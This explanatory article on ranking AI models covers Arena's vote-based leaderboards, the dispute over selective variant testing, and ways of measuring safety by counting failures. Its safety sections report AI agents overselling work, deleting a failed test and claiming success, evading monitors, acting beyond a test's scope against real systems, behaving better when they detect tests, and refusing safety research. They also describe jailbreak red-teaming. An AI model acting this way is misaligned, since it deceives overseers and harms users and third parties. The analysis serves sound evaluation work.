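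Real variants usually differ in true strength, so some of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real. If the true strengths of the ten variants also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the top scorer finishes about 24 points above the average variant, and half of that lead reflects real quality while the rest is luck.

Votes collected after the release reduce the effect of luck on the model's score. If the operator keeps the 1,000 test votes and adds 4,000 new ones, the excess falls to a fifth of its size, from 17 points to 3.4. Discarding the test votes removes the excess immediately, but the margin of error is wider until more votes come in.

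### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns this kind of selection. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than they expected.

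Singh and colleagues found that a few companies had tested many private variants at once and could withhold the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers describe the practice as an undisclosed policy that benefited selected companies, and argue that choosing the best score from many variants inflates the ranking.

Singh and colleagues' second complaint is unequal sampling. On the busiest days, models from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for the research institute Allen AI. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. An uneven schedule mainly makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise, but Singh and colleagues worry more about what companies can do with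 the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with more Arena data might therefore climb the table by training its model on what Arena's visitors ask for, without improving it as much for other users.

The third complaint is about retired models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had stopped appearing in battles, of which 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. They argue that retiring models makes the scores unreliable, because the Bradley-Terry model needs stable conditions and a well-connected schedule. Old votes can keep a retired model connected to the others, but they don't measure how it would do on the prompts people write now.

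"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends five changes to Arena: publish every score, including scores for private variants; limit each company to a stated number of variants, such as three at a time; retire the same share of proprietary and open models; return to the adaptive sampling rule from 2024; and list every retired model. Publishing every score would do the most to make first place accurate, because readers could see how many attempts it took. The sampling rule is a weaker proposal because, although it wouldn't favour famous names, it is poorly suited to finding the best model, as noted earlier.

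### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Larger companies, it said, submitted more because they built more. These points address the charge of favouritism better than the statistical one, because a company with 27 variants ready gains more from the rule than a company with two, even if the rule is the same for both.

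Arena's figures for the size of the effect are convincing. It said that a plot in the paper, which showed simulated gains of more than 100 points, used an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 for that case, or 12 after allowing for 30% ties. Luck alone therefore adds about a tenth of the gain shown in the plot, though 11 points would still have been enough to change the leader in September or November.

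The two sides also disagreed about an experiment in which Cohere submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20). Arena correctly called the difference ordinary statistical noise, since with margins that wide, two identical models would differ by at least 15 points more than a third of the time. But the experiment is also a small example of the problem, because a company that published only the higher score would have gained from the noise.

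Other disputes were partly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also pointed out that the training experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself, because it used Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge. That objection is fair, and the experiment is best taken as evidence that Arena's prompts have a style a model can learn.

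Arena promised to label retired models clearly and to mark some scores as provisional. At first it planned to mark scores only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The broader "preliminary" label described earlier, which Arena's changelog dates to September 2025, covers every model that a company tests anonymously before release. Arena was still using the label on 22 November 2026, for Gemini 4 Neon in its *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking based on agent sessions.

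A label warns readers but leaves the test votes in the score. Arena has sometimes also excluded earlier votes. In July 2026 it recalculated claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The four did not include the text leaderboard, where the model ranked first in September, and the changelog gives no reason for the recalculation. Arena said in its reply that it publishes results only for publicly available models. A reader who wants to correct a score for selection therefore has to ask the company how many variants it tried.

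### An audit of first place

An auditor with access to the votes can check a claim to first place in an afternoon, apart from the last step.

1. Save the vote file, and write down the scoring rule and the smallest gap that matters before looking at the result.
2. Calculate the interval for the difference between the leader and each close rival from the joint fit. Check that the direct votes between them point the same way.
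3. Simulate the scores and report each contender's chance of being best.
4. Find the most influential votes, drop them and refit. Compare the number needed with the square root of the leader's vote count, and check whether the votes share a user, a prompt or an opponent.
5. Refit without each model in turn, then without each source of votes.
6. Ask how many variants the company tested, and recalculate the leader's score from votes cast after its release.
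7. If the lead is still in doubt, collect a fixed number of new votes between the top two and analyse them once. If that would cost more than the answer is worth, publish the models as tied.

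## Comparing models on safety by preference

An operator can also ask judges which of two answers is safer and fit the same Bradley-Terry model to their votes. But most pairs contain nothing unsafe, so most votes carry no information about safety. Even the AI model that ranks first may not be safe enough to use.

### The question judges answer

In April 2022, Anthropic described one of the first large collections of such votes. Crowd workers tried to provoke a model into saying harmful things and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. They made about 42,000 of these comparisons, and about 44,000 in which they chose the more helpful reply to an ordinary request. The models Anthropic trained on these votes tended to become evasive, because a refusal is rarely the more harmful reply.

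Later that year, Anthropic tested Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model applies written principles to judge harmlessness in place of people. Crowd workers compared 24 versions of Anthropic's models, casting 8,135 votes on harmlessness and 10,274 on helpfulness, and rated the models trained with the new method as more harmless than those trained on human votes. This time, Anthropic told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older models' harmlessness scores were much closer together than before, and Anthropic suspected that the new instruction was the reason. The scores were also imprecise, with a margin of roughly ±26 points, because each version appeared in only about 680 harmlessness comparisons.

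In 2023, researchers at Peking University had annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank the pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The safe-or-unsafe mark matters most here because a ranking alone can't show that both answers were unsafe.

Newer safety rankings tend to count failures instead of votes.

### Disagreement about refusals

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One model gives the figure with a warning, and the other refuses. Some judges will call the refusal safer because nobody can misuse it, while others will say that it leaves a worried parent without an answer. Careful judges can disagree about this, so attention checks won't remove the disagreement.

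If 55% of judges prefer refusals on such prompts, the refusing model leads by 35 rating points. If one judge in ten then switches to preferring the other model, the share falls to 45% and the refusing model trails by 35 points. The choice of judges or the wording of their instructions can therefore decide which model ranks as safer, however many votes the operator collects.

Models can differ in what they refuse even when none of them does anything harmful. The UK AI Security Institute ran scenarios in which models had the chance to sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused certain research tasks, for example because they objected to the direction of the research. Since every pair of models ties on sabotage, a judge who had to pick the safer one would be choosing between a model that helps with safety research and one that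 sometimes refuses, and neither choice is obviously right.

A better method is to decide beforehand which prompts a model should answer and which it should refuse, and to report an error rate for each group. Model A might answer 2% of the prompts it should refuse and refuse 20% of those it should answer, while model B might answer 4% and refuse 3%. A bank's help desk and a children's homework service could reasonably choose different models. When experts can't agree on a prompt, the operator can publish how their votes split instead of converting the split into a safety score.

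### Why rare failures need so many prompts

Suppose model A gives an unsafe answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and model B to 2 in 1,000, and their failures are independent. A pair of answers is decisive only if exactly one of them is unsafe. The chances are

only B fails: 0.002 × 0.999 = 0.001998

only A fails: 0.001 × 0.998 = 0.000998

which add up to about 0.3% of prompts. A wins two thirds of those decisive pairs. By the sample-size formula given earlier, telling the models apart with the usual 5% test and 80% power takes about 70 decisive pairs, and finding 70 takes about 23,500 prompts.

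| Failure rates of A and B | Share of pairs that are decisive | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 26% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 3% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.3% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 0.03% | 235,000 |

B fails twice as often as A in every row. But when the failure rates are 0.1% for A and 0.2% for B, and ties count as half-wins, A leads by only a third of a rating point.

These figures assume that judges call a tie whenever both answers are safe. If they have to pick one and do so at random, A wins 50.05% of all votes, and detecting that lead takes about 7.8 million votes. If they pick by something other than safety, such as tone, the ranking can reverse. B cancels A's advantage by winning 50.05% of the votes on pairs where both answers are safe, which takes a preference for B's tone that switches only one vote in 2,000.

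Asking evaluators which answer they prefer takes about 23,500 prompts per model, as does marking each answer safe or unsafe and comparing the two failure rates. Marking the answers also gives the failure rates themselves, whereas the votes show only which model failed less often.

Using the same prompts for both models helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the extreme case, B fails on every prompt that A fails on, so all the decisive pairs go against B. Six such pairs are enough to pass the 5% test, and about 7,900 prompts give an 80% chance of finding six. In practice, 15% to 50% of successful attacks on one AI agent also work on others, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025). Sharing prompts is what reduces the number needed, so an evaluator who counts failures prompt by prompt gets the same saving.

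The most serious failures are rarer than anything in the table. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real third-party systems and found three, or about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and those contained a fourth case. At a rate of one in 47,000, showing that one model does this twice as often as another would take about 1.1 million transcripts from each.

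### Choosing harder prompts

Choosing prompts that make models fail more often reduces the number of prompts needed. In the table, raising both failure rates a hundredfold, from 0.1% and 0.2% to 10% and 20%, cuts that number from 23,500 to 200.

Red-teaming platforms do this by inviting people to attack the models. On Gray Swan Arena, which Zou describes as the world's largest public platform of this kind, attackers got 50 agents from ten leading laboratories to violate policies 60,000 times, about once every 25 chats. The violations included posting passwords on social media and erasing home directories. The platform counts violations, so nobody has to judge which of two agents behaved worse. If one agent broke its rules in 4% of chats and another in 8%, about 560 chats with each would be enough to tell them apart.

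A ranking from such a test applies to people who attack models, but the order may differ for everyone else. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, which tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and 1 in 100 is an ordinary but delicate question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on jailbreak attempts | 10% | 40% |
| Fails on delicate questions | 5% | 1% |
| Unsafe answers per 10,000 requests | 6 | 5 |

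A test made only of jailbreaks puts model A far ahead of model B, but B gives slightly fewer unsafe answers in ordinary use. An operator can keep most of the test's efficiency by measuring each kind of prompt separately and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs. The weights are usually the least reliable part, since few outsiders know how often people try to jailbreak a given service.

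Test conditions can greatly change a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is good evidence that the failure happens under those conditions, which is often what a developer most needs to know. It is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary users, and it isn't comparable to the three cases in 141,000 transcripts, which measure something different.

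Harder prompts also look more like tests. UK AISI found that models, when asked, could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate is too low, and models that are better at recognising tests gain an advantage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a limit of fixed tests, and adds monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

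### A safer model may still be unsafe

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, which is a serious defect when comparing models on safety. If A fails on 10% of requests and B on 20%, A's lead is the same whether the requests are dangerous or far milder. A model can also rank first when every model in the ranking is unfit for the job. Zou reports attack success rates of 100% in Gray Swan's tests, yet a ranking of those agents would still list one as the "safest".

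Even when safety is measured directly, the model that ranks safest isn't necessarily safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of its time because it had the lowest score on a risk index, but the lowest score in a group can still be high.

Some rankings also grade models on an absolute scale. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models out of 100, with an A from 80, a B from 65, a C from 50 and a D below that. The models ranked 2nd to 16th all get a B, so two models can be fourteen places apart and have the same grade. The cut-offs still need justification, and an average can hide a weak result. GPT-5.4 Mini's part-scores of 57, 100 and 64 average 74, a B, although 57 alone would be a C.

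Money is a more natural unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A government can compare that cost with what it thinks a criminal group could afford. The top of the ranking matters to a company that wants the supplier with the best safeguards. But as the subtitle, *Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model*, suggests, the bottom matters more for public safety, because an attacker can choose the model with the worst safeguards.

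Checking one model against a fixed standard can take far fewer prompts than ranking two models. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 3,000 prompts, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a model that failed that often would give no unsafe answers only 5% of the time. (In general, zero failures in n tests rule out rates above about 3/n.) Showing that A fails at 1 in 1,000 and B at 2 in 1,000 takes nearly eight times as many prompts for each model. But a model is likely to pass the fixed standard only if its true failure rate is well below it. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes only 22% of the time.

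### How one score hides a severe failure

When judges vote for the better answer overall, a model loses one vote for a dangerous answer, the same as for a clumsy sentence. Suppose model B has a more pleasant manner than model A and wins 55% of votes on ordinary requests, but on 1 request in 1,000 it gives dangerous instructions and always loses. B's lead falls only from 34.9 Elo points to 34.5. B would have to give dangerous instructions on 1 request in 11 for the two models to tie.

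Asking voters only about safety keeps them from trading danger against charm, but losing a vote over a rude remark still counts the same as losing one over help with a weapon. *ODCV-Bench*, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent's performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules, grades the severity of violations from 0 to 5. It reports both the average severity and the share of scenarios with a severity of at least 3. If one agent scores 1 in every scenario and another scores 5 in eight scenarios and 0 in the rest, both average 1, but the share of scenarios scoring at least 3 is 0% for the first agent and 20% for the second.

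Some safety failures win votes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that on hard tasks, runs in which an AI cheats and overstates its work accomplish less but look better to a reviewer. AI reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and what kind to expect. If a model misreports its success in 2% of sessions and judges prefer the false report 70% of the time, it gains about 3 points over an equally good honest rival, which is more than the gap between the top two models in Arena's September table.

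Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for this behaviour directly in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, using data from the research organisation Transluce and a public collection. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Zhang counted cases of overselling, which meant suggesting that the work was more complete or better checked than the transcript showed, and of monitor evasion, which meant weakening the oversight or review of the work. Severe cases of each appeared in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. Someone voting on the final summaries would have missed many of them, because the evidence is in the agent's earlier steps. Zhang instead validated a language model as a judge and had it score every full transcript against a written rubric.

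### The cost of false alarms

An automatic judge's errors can make it much harder to compare models on rare failures. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe sessions but also flags 1% of safe ones. For a model that fails once in 1,000 sessions, it flags 1.09% of sessions, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false. For a model that fails twice as often, it flags 1.18%. Telling the two models apart then takes about 220,000 sessions per model, instead of the 23,500 needed with a judge that makes no errors.

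Having people read the flagged sessions removes most of that burden. With perfect readers, the evaluator needs about 26,000 sessions per model, and people have to read only about 300 of them. But if the judge misses more of one model's failures, perhaps because that model's explanations are more persuasive, reading the flagged sessions won't reveal it, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. A few hundred would expose a judge that misses common failures, but not one that misses failures as rare as one in 10,000.

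### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena built its reputation on votes, but it took a different approach when it began ranking models on alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which it builds from real sessions in which models work as agents for its users. The index measures how often things go wrong, using signals that include

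- unauthorised actions, which the user didn't ask for
- false attribution, in which the model credits a statement or fact to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, in which the model claims to have finished a task that it hasn't

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding round, quotes the company as explaining that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that Arena wants to check how models behave in actual use. On the first version of the table, OpenAI's models took the top places, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Arena's Coding Index of 22 November ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and Claude Opus 5.5 second. The dates and some of the model versions differ, so the two tables aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can rank higher on one than on the other.

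Arena describes its agent rankings as "causal, per-signal scores", calculated from millions of sessions. It scores each signal separately and combines several into an index. The Coding Index, for example, covers task completion, praise against complaints, steerability (how well a model follows the user's corrections) and reliability with command-line tools. "Causal" presumably means that the scores should reflect the effect of replacing one model with another, not differences in the users or tasks each model happened to get. Raw failure counts would mix the two if people gave their riskiest jobs to the strongest models.

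Two changes that Arena made to other agent signals that autumn show how much the choice of denominator affects a failure rate. Its steerability score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user's correction. A model that made 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 18 would have scored 90%, while one that made only two mistakes and fixed one would have scored 50%. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn that it can judge, so getting things right the first time counts. In October, it replaced a score for recovering from command-line errors with one for errors per call, and a language model now decides which errors were the agent's fault.

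The ranking on deceptive completion also depends on whether lies are counted per task or per failure. If model A fails at 10% of its tasks and lies about a fifth of those failures, it lies about 2% of its tasks. If model B fails at 30% and lies about a tenth of those failures, it lies about 3% of its tasks. A is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid false reports, but B is more honest about its failures, which may matter more to a safety researcher who expects both models to become more capable.

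Session length also affects how many tasks include an unsafe action. Claude Fable 5.2 took an hour on the median Coding Index task, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its "high" setting, took about five minutes. If every minute of work carried a 0.05% chance of an unauthorised action for both agents, 3% of the hour-long tasks would include one, compared with 0.2% of the five-minute tasks. When an index adds several signals together, their weights determine how many false attributions count as much as one unauthorised action. A reader worried about one kind of failure is better off looking at that signal by itself.

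The index's great advantage is its volume of data. Arena's Coding Index covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, an average of about 15,400 sessions per model. At that sample size, a failure rate of 2% has a margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, and a rate of 0.1% has a margin of about ±0.05. That is precise enough to rank models on common failures, but not on rare ones like the break-ins that Anthropic searched for. If every model did this once in 47,000 sessions, it would turn up in an average model's sessions about a third of the time.

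### When to use votes and when to count failures

Counting works well for any failure that people can define beforehand and recognise when they see it. For example, an evaluator can usually tell from the logs whether an agent deleted files without permission. Comparing models on such failures by preference vote discards the failure rate, which is the most useful number, and usually saves no effort.

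Votes are better where no clear line separates acceptable replies from failures. Two replies to someone in distress may both be free of errors, and a counsellor can still say which is kinder or less likely to make things worse. The same goes for how much detail to give about computer viruses, or how firmly to correct a false belief about vaccines. Scores out of ten would be less reliable because judges apply different standards. Votes can also help before anyone has written a rubric. Reading a few hundred pairs and asking judges to explain their choices is an easy way to find out which failures to count.

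An evaluator can also get an absolute result from comparisons by comparing each model's replies with a fixed standard. For each prompt, experts write a reply they consider barely acceptable, and judges say whether the model's reply is safer or less safe. The share of replies judged less safe is a failure rate that doesn't depend on which other models are in the test. Writing the standard replies takes expert time, so the method is practical for a few hundred prompts on delicate subjects but not for tens of thousands.

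An evaluator choosing a model to buy or release can use both methods in a fixed order. The evaluator first sets a maximum rate for each severe failure, tests every candidate against these limits, and drops those that don't pass. If none pass, there is nothing to rank. Otherwise, judges compare only the remaining models, and they can vote on overall quality because an appealing style can no longer make up for a severe failure rate above the limit.
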